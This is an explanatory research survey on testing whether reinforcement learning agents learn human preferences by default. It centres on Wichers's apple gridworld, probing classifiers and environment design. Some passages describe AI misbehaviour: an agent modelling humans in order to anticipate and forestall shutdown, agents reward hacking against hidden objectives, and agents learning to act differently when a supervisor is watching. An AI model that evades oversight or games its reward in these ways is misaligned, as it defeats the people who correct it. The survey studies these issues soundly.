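# Testing whether reinforcement learning agents learn human preferences by default, in small simulated worlds

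## What is being tested, and why in a small simulated world

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. People who share the agent's surroundings may respond to its actions by helping it, obstructing it or switching it off. How they respond depends on what they want, and the agent's reward may depend on their response. Some researchers have therefore suspected that such an agent will learn what people want without being taught. A preference is *learned by default* when an agent represents it internally after training only on its own reward, and never on the preference itself.

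In 2020 and 2021, researchers looked for this effect in small simulated worlds, where a programmed character called the simulated human takes the place of the person. The experimenter writes this character's preference function, a rule that determines whether each state of the world satisfies the preference. The experimenter can therefore check any guess about the preference against the correct answer.

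### Agents, activations and classifiers

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent observes its environment, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. The rule that turns observations into actions is its policy. Nobody tells the agent which action would have been right. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time. Taking one more apple may gain the agent a point now but lose it five points a minute later, when the owner comes to take the apples back. A good policy has to account for such delayed losses, so the agent usually estimates future reward from what it observes now.

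In these agents, a neural network does this work. It passes the observation through successive layers of simple arithmetic units, and each unit produces a number for the next layer to use. These numbers, called the network's activations, form a new description of the observation, which training has shaped solely to help the agent get reward.

To find out what information the activations carry, a researcher can train a separate model, called a classifier, on them. A classifier scores how likely an input is to belong to some category, in this case "the preference is satisfied". It learns from examples labeled with the correct answer. A classifier that receives the agent's activations is an activation predictor, and one that receives observations of the environment is an environment predictor. Most of the experiments compare how well these two perform.

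The usual score in the contest is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It equals the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case than to a randomly chosen negative one. Take five situations, three in which the simulated human is content and two in which it is not:

| Situation | Preference satisfied? | Classifier's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.9 |
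| B | yes | 0.7 |
| C | no | 0.6 |
| D | yes | 0.4 |
| E | no | 0.2 |

Three positive cases and two negative ones make six pairs. The classifier scores the positive case higher in five of them, all except D and C, so its AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking gives 1, and random scoring gives 0.5 on average. Only the order of the scores counts, so a classifier can't get a high AUC by always giving the most common answer. If the simulated human is content in 95% of all states, a classifier that always answers "content" is right 95% of the time, but its AUC is 0.5 because every pair is a tie and a tie counts as half.

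### Why an agent might learn what people want

Wichers (2020) argued in *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences* that humans need to understand one another's preferences to achieve their own goals, and that a machine in the real world will probably need to do the same. Wichers argued that even a misaligned agent, whose goals conflict with ours, would have to understand human values to predict when people would shut it down, so that it could take precautions.

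Let φ(s) be the activations from which the network computes its action in state s. If two states produce the same activations, the network chooses the same action in both. Suppose the human is calm in state s and about to turn angry in state s′, and a different action is best in each. An agent that acts well in both must then have φ(s) ≠ φ(s′), so its activations must reflect something about the human's condition, or something correlated with it. Where the same action is best whatever the human prefers, the activations need not differ.

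So the agent is under pressure to learn a preference only if that preference affects how people react. If an owner hates bruised apples but never inspects them, the agent loses nothing by bruising them, and it can predict the owner's behaviour perfectly without knowing about the preference. Likewise, predicting a shutdown requires a model of what makes people shut the agent down, not of everything they value.

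Wichers also cited work by Gallese and Goldman (1998) on mirror neurons, arguing that humans evolved to represent other people's emotions, so an agent may come to do so as well. This is weaker support because a person can model another person by analogy with herself, but an agent that moves left and right and presses buttons can't model a human that way.

The practical aim was to build a better reward from few human labels. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues trained a network on people's judgments and then used it as the reward for an agent. The agent exploited the network's mistakes when they did not update the network often enough. More labels would help, but human labels are expensive. An agent sees far more states of the world than any person could label. If it already represents the human preference, a handful of labels might be enough to find that representation and turn it into a better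 reward. Wichers proposed training the agent on an imperfect reward, extracting what it has learned about people, using that as the new reward, and repeating the process.

### The argument from natural abstractions

In the same year, Wentworth (2020) made a second argument for a similar conclusion in *Alignment By Default*, and it does not require an agent with anything to gain. The question was whether a system that only learns to predict the world would end up with a usable model of human values inside it.

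Wentworth began with a reason for doubt. A simulation that tracked every molecule in a group of people could predict whatever they do, so it would contain everything about their values. But nobody could point to the part that constitutes those values. Predictive power alone doesn't reveal how the values are represented inside the model, which Wentworth called the embedding. The same is true of trees in a molecular simulation of a forest.

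Real neural networks nevertheless have simple embeddings of trees, sometimes as a single neuron and sometimes as a particular direction among a few neurons' activations. Wentworth explained this by proposing that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary that keeps the information relevant to things far away and drops the rest. The presence of a tree may make a detectable difference at the other end of a field, but the exact position of each molecule in its trunk does not. A network with limited capacity benefits from computing such summaries, and many different networks should converge on the same ones. He suggested that human values might be part of the summary "human", roughly as a branching pattern is part of the summary "tree".

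Wentworth gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple embedding of human values. If they did, he gave a 10–20% chance that further training on human feedback would produce a system that pursues those values. This second stage requires some luck, because the feedback has to be good enough to point towards the values already in the model but too noisy for the system to learn the quirks of the feedback process instead. He conceded that no feedback may meet both conditions, and the failure he most expected was a system optimised to look as if it worked. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 7–14%, which fits his overall estimate of about 10% in the short term. His long-term guess was half that.

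One objection is that values are a less natural category than trees, and Wentworth largely agrees. In the discussion under the post, he complained that almost everybody had missed the distinction between human values and their inputs. He was confident that the *inputs* are natural abstractions, since people care about trees, cars and other people and not about quantum fields. He was much less confident about the values themselves, which vary across cultures far more than ideas of what counts as a tree. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a later overview of the idea, reports the 70% as a claim about values but does not rely on it. Wentworth replied there that the figure had been for the inputs, together with the hypothesis of natural abstractions itself, and that he would now put it at 85% or more. The wording of the original post makes it easy to misread the 70% as his estimate for the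 values themselves.

A reviewer of *Alignment By Default* objected that "human values" might mean what an ideal philosopher would settle on after very long reflection, which the reviewer doubted he would recognise even after seeing ten examples. If the phrase instead means whatever people use it to mean, a system could learn it from text, but would learn a mass of contradictions. He thought 10% was much too high. A second, friendlier reviewer restated the argument in terms of learning theory. Labels are scarce, but a system can learn features from plentiful observations, and if the rule behind the labels is simple to express in those features, it needs only a few labels. It still needs some, however, and those can mislead it.

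In this restated form, Wentworth's and Wichers's arguments both imply that a small classifier on top of a trained network should need less data than one that starts from scratch. They differ about the cause. Wentworth argues that the pressure to predict is enough, regardless of the agent's reward. Wichers argues that the cause is the human's effect on the reward, and that an agent in a world without at least simulated humans will not learn human preferences. An experiment that switches the human's effect on the reward on and off can distinguish these causes.

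### Having, using and adopting a preference

Saying that an agent "learns human preferences" can mean different things, which need different evidence. Wichers's test world shows these differences clearly. An agent earns reward by collecting apples, but if it takes too many, the simulated human becomes angry and starts taking them back. The agent can switch on an electric fence that scares the human off, but the fence reduces its reward while it is on, so the best plan is to switch it on only when the human is about to become angry.

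An agent *has* information about the preference if someone can recover from its activations whether the human is content. Taken literally, this condition is very easy to meet, because the image on the screen may contain the same information, just as the molecular simulation contains everything about values. For the claim to be meaningful, the preference should be easier to read from the activations than from the observations, given the same small number of labels.

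An agent *uses* the information if its behaviour depends on it. If a researcher altered only the part of the network that tracks the human's anger, an agent that relies on that part would raise the fence at the wrong time. If the agent's behaviour did not change, the information would be an unused by-product. A classifier's score cannot distinguish these cases, because the classifier only reads the activations without changing them.

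To *adopt* the preference, the agent would have to pursue the human's contentment as a goal, for example by leaving apples on the tree even when the human can't retaliate. Nothing in the apple world rewards that. An agent that plays this game perfectly has an excellent model of when the human gets angry and uses it against the human, by electrifying a fence at the right moment. Wichers described this case when he wrote of a misaligned agent that foresees its own shutdown.

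Wentworth gives separate probabilities for two of these claims: 70% for having a simple embedding, and 10–20% for adopting the values, given that the embedding exists. Most of his pessimism is therefore about the step from having the embedding to adopting the values. Wichers proposes to bring about this step deliberately, by extracting the preference and using it as a reward. The agent then need not care about people, as long as somebody can read off what it has learned about them and train on that.

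### Why real people make poor test subjects

Even the modest claim that an agent has the information is hard to test with real people, partly because computing an AUC requires knowing whether the preference was satisfied in each case. A person's own account of what she wants may not settle this. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, gives the example of King Midas, who specified his preferences inaccurately when he wished for everything he touched to turn into gold, and found that this included his food, his water and his daughter. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* describes preferences as what to use when no right answer exists, such as when judging which of two poems is better. If no right answer exists, there is also no correct label for scoring a classifier. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, even dispute the assumption that preferences adequately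 represent human values.

Asking people what they want does not give a researcher stable labels. *One-step hypothetical preferences* proposes finding out what people want by putting brief hypothetical situations to them, and warns that their replies will sometimes contradict each other, depending on phrasing and timing. It also predicts that the contradictions will follow a pattern and carry information of their own. That may help someone who wants to understand people, but an experimenter would still not know which of two contradictory answers to use as the label. People also change their minds, so a label may be out of date before the agent has finished training.

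Watching what people do instead of asking them raises a different problem, because their behaviour can reflect bias as well as preference. *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* gives the example of people bidding for chocolate. Someone may bid more for a milk chocolate because she values it more, or because the seller's word "sweet" pushed her bid above what the chocolate is worth to her. Several combinations of preference and bias produce exactly the same bids, so no number of bids can show which combination is right. The same problem arises on a large scale in recommender systems. The Alignment Newsletter's summary of a paper by Smitha Milli and colleagues describes a method that treats the value users get from a recommendation as a hidden variable and infers it from their behaviour, instead of equating it with how much they engage.

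The way people are asked about their preferences can also change their answers. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tries to use this effect to make people's stated preferences fit one of two mathematical models. One model assumes that people judge a stretch of behaviour by the reward collected during it, and the other by how far it departs from the best possible behaviour. In one of the study's three interventions, participants see the relevant quantity calculated for them while they choose. This is a sensible way to seek cleaner training data, but it complicates a test of whether an agent has learned what people *really* prefer, since the label may partly be a product of the questionnaire. Preferences may also shift while the agent is learning them, because people who live alongside a machine adapt to it.

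The last obstacle is working out why an agent learned a preference. Suppose a household robot represents its owner's tastes. It may have learned them because the owner's reactions affected its reward, or it may have picked them up from the arrangement of the kitchen, as any network trained on pictures of that kitchen would have. Telling which explanation is right requires a second robot, in the same kitchen with the same owner, for which the owner's displeasure doesn't affect its reward. This comparison is impossible with a real owner, because nobody can repeat the same period of a person's life with a different robot.

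### What a simulated human fixes, and what it costs

A programmed character almost entirely removes these obstacles. Its preference function supplies a correct label for every state, at no cost and in any quantity. Its stated preferences match its actual ones, they change only if the program changes them, and being studied does not affect them. The experimenter can also remove the character's influence on the agent's reward without changing anything else. Wichers did this with a version of the apple world in which the human still takes apples but the agent's reward does not fall as a result.

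The drawback is that the "preference" becomes very simple. In the apple world it is little more than a limit on how many apples the agent may take. That is a much more clearly defined category than human values, and probably more so than "tree", so success there would not answer the main objection to Wentworth. The agent also doesn't need to treat the character as a person. It could treat an angry human who removes apples as a hazard like a hailstorm and score just as well. The character could be given messier preferences. *Full toy model for preference learning* describes a simple agent whose preferences are contradictory and incomplete, along with a procedure for merging them into a single utility function. But the correct label would then depend on the merging procedure, which removes part of the advantage of using a simulation.

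Real people also differ from one another, hide what they want and retaliate in ways that nobody programmed. A small world leaves all of this out. It can show whether the mechanism Wichers described operates under favourable conditions, but it provides little evidence of how strongly that mechanism would operate among real people.

Wichers, at Google Research, published the apple experiment in February 2020 and reported a clear advantage for the activation predictor. Wichers then pursued the idea with Riccardo Volpato, Mislav Jurić and Arun Raja at AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small groups work on AI safety projects. They again used a gridworld and added a world based on the video game Doom. *Extraction of human preferences*, posted in August 2021, describes their mostly disappointing results. A commenter on the post gave the clearest statement of the design. It uses a toy environment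 where the human's preference is exactly specified and affects what happens to the agent, and compares three predictors: one trained on the environment, one trained on the agent's internal state, and one extracted from the agent itself. Jurić replied that the team had set out to do this, and that they had chosen the preferences for their worlds mostly by intuition.

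## Designing the environment and the simulated human

A world built to test whether an agent learns a preference by default can be flawed in several ways. The agent may have no use for the preference, or a single pixel may reveal it to any classifier. In either case, the predictors' scores mean little. An experimenter can rule out most of these flaws on paper, before training anything.

### A preference that the program can compute in every state

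The simulated human's preference has to be *specified*, meaning that the program can compute its correct value in every state. This value, h(s), is 1 if state s satisfies the preference and 0 if it does not.

States are harder to label when the preference depends on the past. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a boat race on a small grid, where the goal is to complete clockwise laps and the score is clockwise motion minus anticlockwise motion. A picture of the grid shows the boat's current position but not how many laps it has completed, so two identical pictures may need different labels. A classifier that sees one picture at a time would therefore fail, and an agent with a memory would beat it only because it can remember earlier frames. A world with such a preference should display the running count or let every predictor see the earlier frames.

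The function should also describe something the human wants. In the AI Safety Camp team's Doom world, the label recorded whom the simulated human was attacking, which is, strictly speaking, a fact about its behaviour rather than about what it wants.

### An effect on the agent's reward and on its best action

The preference must also be *consequential*, meaning that it changes the reward the agent can obtain. Borsa, Munos and Piot (2017) relied on a similar condition in *Observational Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, which studies agents that learn by watching another agent, the teacher, perform a task. The learner has no built-in model of the teacher and sees only the effects of the teacher's actions. Borsa et al. argued that the learner needs an incentive to use those effects, so they correlated its reward with the teacher's behaviour.

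An experiment can show that acting well requires knowing the human's preference only if the agent's *best action* depends on that preference. Changing the agent's reward is not enough. Suppose the human takes three apples on bad days and none on good days, whatever the agent does. The human's mood changes the agent's reward, but the same policy is best on both kinds of day. An agent that estimates its future reward might still track the mood, because doing so would make its estimates more accurate. Finding the mood in its activations would then show only that the agent predicts its reward well.

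Richens and Everitt (2024) needed the same condition in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* to prove that an agent which performs well under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. The condition, which they call domain dependence, is that at least two versions of the environment have no best policy in common. Without it, an agent could memorise one policy and do well everywhere. They also mention finely tuned cases in which a variable changes the spread of the reward but not its average, so the best policy stays the same and the agent's choices carry no information about the variable. Their theorem excludes tasks in which the agent's actions change the environment, so it doesn't cover apple-picking, but the condition still applies there.

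Delay and frequency matter too. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, studied agents that can pursue many different goals, each consisting of up to n steps in sequence, and that succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. They showed how to recover the environment's transition probabilities from such an agent's choices. If an event really has probability P, the recovered value is wrong by at most

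√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

They also proved that nothing useful can be recovered from an agent that optimises only the next step. If the simulated human is meant to test foresight, its reaction should therefore come some time after the action that could have prevented it.

The formula also suggests that rare reactions make poor tests. With n = 20 and δ = 0.1, the error for an event with probability 0.5 is at most about 0.17. For an event with probability 0.05, the bound is about 0.07, which is larger than the probability itself, so the theorem doesn't rule out an agent that treats the event as impossible. The theorem doesn't cover a gridworld agent with a single goal, but such an agent has similarly little reason to learn about a human who hardly ever intervenes.

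### The stake, with a worked example

The *stake* measures how much the agent's reward depends on taking the human's preference into account. It is the reward of the best policy that does so, minus the reward of the best policy that ignores the preference.

An agent picks one apple at every step, and each apple is worth 1 point. The simulated human comes once per episode, when the number of apples the agent holds reaches a limit of either 4 or 8, with equal odds. The human takes 5 points from the agent, whose score can fall below zero. The colour of the human's hat shows the limit from the start. The agent's only decision is when to raise a fence, which keeps the human from taking anything. Raising the fence lowers the agent's score by 1 point, plus 0.5 for each step until the human arrives, and the fence stays up until then. The preference function h(s) equals 1 as long as the agent holds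 fewer apples than the human's limit.

| Plan | Cost if the limit is 4 | Cost if the limit is 8 | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the hat and raise the fence one apple before the human comes | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Always raise the fence at 3 apples | 1.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Raise it at 7 apples if the human has not yet come | 5 | 1.5 | 3.25 |
| Never raise it | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The agent uses the preference only in the plan where it checks the hat, which loses 1.5 points per episode on average. The best of the other plans, always raising the fence at 3 apples, loses 2.5, so using the preference gains the agent an average of 1 point per episode.

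If the running cost is zero, the agent loses 1 point for raising the fence, no matter when it does so. An agent that raises it at the first step of every episode loses the same 1 point as an agent that studies the hat and waits, so the stake is zero. The human still gets angry at the same moments and still takes 5 points from an agent without a fence, so the agent needs to know that a visit is coming. But it has no reason to learn when the visit will come, and therefore no reason to learn the limit, which is this human's entire preference.

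Raising the running cost increases the stake only up to a point. If the fence's running cost is c per step, the stake is 2c until c reaches 0.8, where it peaks at 1.6 points. Beyond that, the stake shrinks, because an agent that can't read the hat does better by risking a visit at 4 apples and raising the fence only at 7. From c = 4 the stake is zero again, because even a perfectly timed fence uses up as many points as it saves. The stake also depends on the odds. At the original running cost of 0.5, if 95% of the humans come at 4 apples, an agent that always raises the fence at 3 is rarely wrong, and the stake falls to 0.1, a difference that ordinary training noise could easily hide.

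Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) give the general form of this calculation in *Agent Incentives*. They call an observation *material* if the highest reward an agent can expect is lower without it. In a 12-step version of the apple example, the agent can expect 10.5 points with the hat in view and 9.5 without it, so the stake is 1 point. They define the value of information in the same way, but only for variables that the agent's decision does not affect. These include the human's limit, which the program fixes before the agent acts, but not the human's anger, which the agent causes by picking apples.

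They define a variable as having a *response incentive* if every optimal policy responds to changes in it, which corresponds to the condition that the best action depends on the preference. When the agent loses no reward for keeping the fence up, some optimal policies wait for the right moment and others raise the fence at once, so the preference has no response incentive. Training may produce either kind, so an agent in that world could still learn the preference by accident.

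The agent does not have to observe the preference directly. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a program that receives students' gender and high school and predicts their university grades. In their hypothetical population, race influences which school a student attends, and the school influences the grade. The best predictor then responds to race without receiving it as an input, and it need not respond to gender, which doesn't help predict grades. In the apple example, the hat corresponds to the high school.

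### Appearance that does not give the answer away

The hat also makes the invented world a bad test because its colour reveals the human's limit. A classifier that has learned to read the colour only has to count the apples, so using the agent's activations can hardly improve its predictions.

Agents take such shortcuts as readily as classifiers do. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an agent trained on 47 levels of the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog* and rewarded for moving forward. Saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most influence a network, highlighted the on-screen timer, clouds and background textures. The timer advances as the character does, so it was a good guide to progress on those levels, but it may be useless on others. Randomising colours, positions and backgrounds breaks most links of this kind. Wichers randomised the colours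 and the positions of buttons and apples in the apple gridworld, though the stated aim was to make the world more diverse and realistic.

Recolouring objects can't remove a correlation that the program itself creates. In the video game *Pong*, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so their heights almost always match. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) describes agents that seem to track the ball but actually use the opponent's behaviour as a stand-in for it. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) explains that such an agent misses the ball if the opponent starts to move differently. Giving the agent a list of objects instead of pixels doesn't help much either. Agents given such a list coped well with changes of colour but still failed after most changes to the game's rules.

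The apple world has a similar built-in link if the human's limit never varies. If every human comes once there are 4 apples, "the human is content" and "there are fewer than 4 apples" describe the same states. An agent that counts apples for its own purposes would then look like one that has learned the human's preference. The limit has to change between episodes, and the intended cue should be the only thing on the screen that changes with it.

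To find out whether a shortcut remains, the experimenter can score each combination of preference and appearance separately. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) measures the gap between a model's error on its worst such group and its average error, because a low average can hide a bad failure on a small group. It studies language-model agents that learn to search the web for factual questions and run code for mathematical ones. During training, the factual questions come with a pair of answer tags. Adding the same tags to a mathematical question makes the agent search the web, even though the task calls for code.

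### Neither too easy nor too hard

Even without an obvious shortcut, the preference may be so simple that a classifier can learn it from observations without help from the agent. The commenter who had set out the design of *Extraction of human preferences* suspected this of the apple world's "too many apples". A preference can also be too complex, and the commenter gave the example of a human who judges how sublime a haiku is, which would probably confuse the agent as well. Between these extremes there should be a "goldilocks zone" where extraction is worthwhile, because the agent has mastered nuances of the preference that a predictor trained on the environment struggles with. The commenter asked why the team thought its worlds lay in this zone.

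Jurić said the team chose its environments mostly by intuition and adjusted them as results came in. He thought the gridworld was probably on the easy side. Two members tried many set-ups in Doom. Jurić and Arun Raja began building an environment based on the strategy game *StarCraft II*, but training there was unstable and took a lot of compute, and the team dropped it when the Doom results were negative. Jurić also recalled that someone on the team, probably Riccardo Volpato, had proposed studying which kinds of environment suit the experiment.

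Changing the design as results come in can bias the final comparison. If the experimenters keep adjusting the world until the activation predictor outperforms the environment predictor, the result partly reflects their choices. They can avoid this by setting the preference's difficulty using the environment predictor alone, before they examine any agent. If that predictor is almost perfect after fifty labels, the preference is too easy. If it is still near chance after many thousands, the preference is too hard or the screen doesn't show it. With a suitable preference, the predictor scores poorly with few labels and well with many, because the information is visible but hard to extract.

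The invented world could meet this standard if the hat were removed and the human's limit depended on whether the number of baskets around its house was odd or even. The baskets would come in every shape and colour. A classifier trained on fifty labelled pictures would struggle to learn both what counts as a basket and that the number matters. An agent might practise for millions of steps and would lose reward for each mistimed fence, so its activations might come to contain a count that a small classifier could use immediately. It is unclear whether training would produce such a count, because the agent might just learn to always raise the fence at 3 apples.

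### Specified preferences that cost the agent nothing

Many test worlds in AI safety contain a precisely specified preference but can't show whether agents learn preferences by default, because the preference never affects the agent during training. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, the best-known collection, Leike and colleagues gave each world a reward function R, which the agent receives, and a performance function R\*, which measures what the designers want and is hidden from the agent. They call a world a specification problem if the two functions differ and a robustness problem if they are the same.

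One specification problem concerns side effects. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step, and a box blocks its way. Pushing the box into a corner, where nobody can get it out again, subtracts 10 points from R\* and nothing from R. The preference about the box is perfectly specified, but its stake is zero. Respecting it lowers the agent's reward, because the route that keeps the box movable is longer. Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms on their worlds, and both learned to collect the visible reward quite well but did badly on the hidden performance functions. The researchers had expected this result, and it is not evidence against learning by default, because an agent in the box world would have had exactly the same experience if the designers had not cared about boxes.

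Two of the other worlds come closer. In the absent supervisor problem, a shortcut to the goal crosses a yellow tile. A supervisor is present in half of all episodes, and the agent loses 30 points for stepping on the tile only in those episodes. The agent can see whether the supervisor is there, and its best route depends on this, so it has reason to learn whether anybody is watching. It has less reason to learn the designers' actual preference, that it should never step on the tile, because that preference is the same in every episode.

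In the friend or foe problem, the agent's best strategy depends on another character's intentions. The agent must choose between two boxes. In one room, a friend guesses its choice and puts the reward in that box, so the agent does best by sticking to one box. In another, a foe guesses too but puts the reward in the box the agent is least likely to choose, so the agent does best by choosing unpredictably. Leike and colleagues trained the agent on each room separately, so no agent ever had to tell a friend from a foe. Mixing the rooms in training, with a cue less obvious than their colours, would make this a much better test.

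Later studies have reused the gridworlds with language models. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained models of up to 14 billion parameters on the visible reward. The visible reward rose, but performance on the hidden objective did not improve and sometimes got worse. They argue that a competent model finds a rewarding habit early, explores too little, and never discovers the safe policy. In the box world, though, even perfect exploration would not reveal the penalty, because the agent never receives it.

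*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) uses a one-bit danger signal to make the hidden objective learnable. But this signal is close to a label, so an agent that learns from it has not learned the preference by default.

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, used worlds in which the human has finished acting before the agent arrives. In one, Alice, the simulated human, has walked through a room that contains a vase. The robot's specified reward is only for reaching a door on the far side, but the experimenters' true reward also penalises broken vases. Alice no longer reacts to anything, so breaking the vase doesn't reduce the robot's specified reward. But she walked around the vase and left it intact, so she probably wanted it unbroken.

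For each candidate reward function θ, their algorithm adds up the probabilities of all the histories by which Alice could have produced the present state s₀, assuming she usually chooses actions that serve θ. It then picks the θ that makes s₀ most probable and adds this inferred reward to the specified one. A robot that planned with the combined reward walked around the vase, while one that planned with only the specified reward broke it. In another room, the specified reward was zero, but two apples lay in a basket that had started empty, and the robot began to harvest apples.

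The method needs a known model of the environment and hand-written features, and it infers only what Alice's behaviour can reveal. The robot inferred nothing about the vase, and broke it, when the vase stood far from any route she would have taken. When the robot found a toy train running and a battery gone, it inferred that Alice wanted the train to run and that she disliked batteries, because the two preferences explain the scene almost equally well.

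Shah and colleagues designed the algorithm that made all these inferences to look for preferences, so the inferences are not evidence that an agent trained on its own reward would make them. They do show how an apple world could have the same problem as the household robot's kitchen, where the arrangement of the room may reveal the owner's tastes. The opening scene should therefore be independent of the preference, apart from the intended cue.

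### A behavioural check before any probing

After training, the agent's behaviour can show whether it responds to the preference at all. In the invented example, any plan that ignores the cue has an average penalty of at least 2.5 points per episode. An agent that averages 1.7 over many episodes must therefore be responding to the human's limit or to something that varies with it. An average of 2.5 could come from raising the fence at 3 apples every time.

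The experimenter can separate the limit from the things that vary with it by changing one and leaving the rest alone. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya et al., 2021) describes how to do this in a simulator, which can rewind an episode and replay it with the same random numbers. Two agents were put in a T-shaped maze with a reward pill at one end. Agent A had trained only in mazes where the type of floor, grass or sand, always went with the same position of the pill. Agent B had trained on all four combinations. In mazes like those of A's training, both found the pill about 99% of the time, so an observer could not have told them apart. When the experimenters moved the pill independently of the floor, B still found it 99.6% of the time, but A found it only about half the time. When they changed the floor instead, A's choice almost always followed it, while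 B's stayed close to 50:50.

For the apple example, the experimenter would freeze the trained agent, save a starting state and make two copies with the same random numbers. The human's limit is 4 in the first copy and 8 in the second. The cue has to change with the limit, because the agent can't respond to a difference it can't see on the screen. An agent that has learned the preference raises the fence at 3 apples in the first copy and at 7 in the second. A third copy keeps the limit and changes only colours and positions, which shouldn't affect when the agent raises the fence.

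Good behaviour in a single version of a world is much weaker evidence than good behaviour across several versions. Çağatan and Zhao tested a model in a gridworld where a tile sometimes switches the agent off and the desired behaviour is to accept the interruption. The model got a high safety score, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for an item to collect. When it was switched off, it concluded that it had picked the item up.

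If the agent puts up the fence at the same moment whichever human is present, the experimenter should recheck the stake and the length of training before probing the agent's activations. A probe might still find the human's limit in the activations, because the cue is on the screen, but the agent would not be using that limit to time the fence.

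## Extracting the preference from an agent in the apple gridworld

In the apple experiment, Wichers trained classifiers on just 50 labelled examples each and measured how well they detected whether the simulated human was content. Classifiers given the agent's activations reached an average AUC of 0.93, while those given the screen image reached 0.80. Wichers took this gap as evidence that agents learn human preferences by default. The strength of that evidence depends on what the labels recorded and how the comparison agent behaved.

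### The rules of the apple world

The agent sees the world as an image. The upper part shows the human as horizontal stripes and the apples the agent has collected as vertical stripes, against a checkerboard background. The lower part shows the agent and two buttons. At each step the agent can move left, move right or click the button beneath it. One button collects apples and the other turns on the electric fence.

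While the fence is on, it lowers the agent's reward at every step. It turns off once it has scared away an angry human who comes to take apples back. Each episode lasts a random number of steps, and the agent's input includes the number left.

Because the two buttons are in different places, the agent has to leave the apple button early enough to reach the other one before the human gets angry. Its best action therefore depends on how close the human is to anger, as a consequential preference requires.

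Wichers does not report the size of the rewards and penalties, so readers can't calculate how much reward was at stake. Wichers also does not say whether the human's limit changes between episodes, so the agent may have needed only to count apples.

### Training the agent on reward alone

The agents were deep Q-networks, a design that *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced for seven Atari video games. A deep Q-network takes in an image and outputs a number, called a Q-value, for each possible action. The Q-value estimates how much reward the agent will collect if it takes that action and plays as well as it can afterwards. Later rewards count for less, by a factor of γ per step. The agent usually takes the action with the highest Q-value, but sometimes takes a random one so that it keeps trying different actions. In the Atari experiments,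 the share of random actions fell from 100% to 10% over the first million frames.

To improve the estimates, training compares each one with what happened next. If action a in state s brought reward r and led to state s′, the target for Q(s, a) is

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. Suppose the agent turns on the fence and loses 1 point, and the network values the best action in the next state at 8. With γ = 0.9, the target is −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2. If the network had valued turning on the fence at 5, training adjusts its weights to move that estimate towards 6.2. When the human takes an apple, the loss lowers the estimate for the step before, then for the step before that, and so on. In this way the agent can come to act on a threat several steps ahead, although its only feedback is the reward.

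Consecutive frames are very similar, so training on them in order can make the estimates unstable. Mnih and colleagues therefore stored the agent's most recent experiences and trained the network on random samples of them.

Wichers trained agents with various hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training, and kept the ones that earned the most reward. The activations came from the last hidden layer, the final stage before the Q-values. In the network of Mnih and colleagues, this layer has 256 units, and each Q-value is a weighted sum of their outputs plus a constant:

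Q(s, a) = w_a · φ(s) + b_a.

Here φ(s) stands for the layer's activations, and w_a and b_a are the weights and constant for action a. The Q-values depend on the screen only through these activations, so this layer is a natural place to look for the preference.

It may not be the best place, though. In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) trained three agents to spread out over three landmarks. They then used a linear classifier on the activations in one agent's network to predict which landmark another agent would end up at. The classifier was 50–70% accurate on the first hidden layer, less accurate on the second and last hidden layer, and about as accurate as guessing (33%) on the network's outputs. The researchers suggested that the second layer is more specialized for choosing an action and loses some of the information about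 other agents. Those agents were trained with a different algorithm, but if the apple agents were similar, an earlier layer might have scored even higher than 0.93.

### The labels and the number of examples

Wichers collected a random sample of activations and labeled each one 0 if the human was angry or the fence had scared it away, and 1 otherwise.

Wichers chose classifier settings by random search, separately for each method and dataset. For each combination of settings, Wichers trained a classifier on 50 examples, evaluated it on 100, and averaged the scores over four splits of the data. The final comparison used the best combination in ten new runs, each with 50 training and 500 validation examples. For methods that used activations, Wichers repeated these runs on each of the four best agents, so the 0.93 is an average over forty runs.

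The classifiers depended on more than 50 labels, because the evaluation examples used in the search to choose the best settings also had to be labelled. The comparison is still fair, since every method had the same allowance. But someone using 50 labels to read a real person's preference from an agent would need either more labels or settings already known to work.

Wichers also used early stopping, which ends training once the score on held-out examples stops improving. Wichers doesn't say which examples these were. If they were the 500 validation examples, every score in the results is probably slightly too high.

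### Four ways to read the activations

The simplest method computes the AUC of every neuron in the layer on the labelled examples, then uses the activation of the neuron with the highest AUC as the prediction. This is an *extracted predictor*, meaning one made from parts of the agent. Some neurons will score well by luck. If a layer had 256 independent neurons with no information about the human, the best of them would still be likely to exceed an AUC of 0.7 on 50 evenly split labels. Its AUC on 500 new examples would drop to about 0.5, which is why the validation examples are so important.

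The second method trains a small neural network on all the activations together. It can find a preference that is spread over many neurons or depends on a combination of them.

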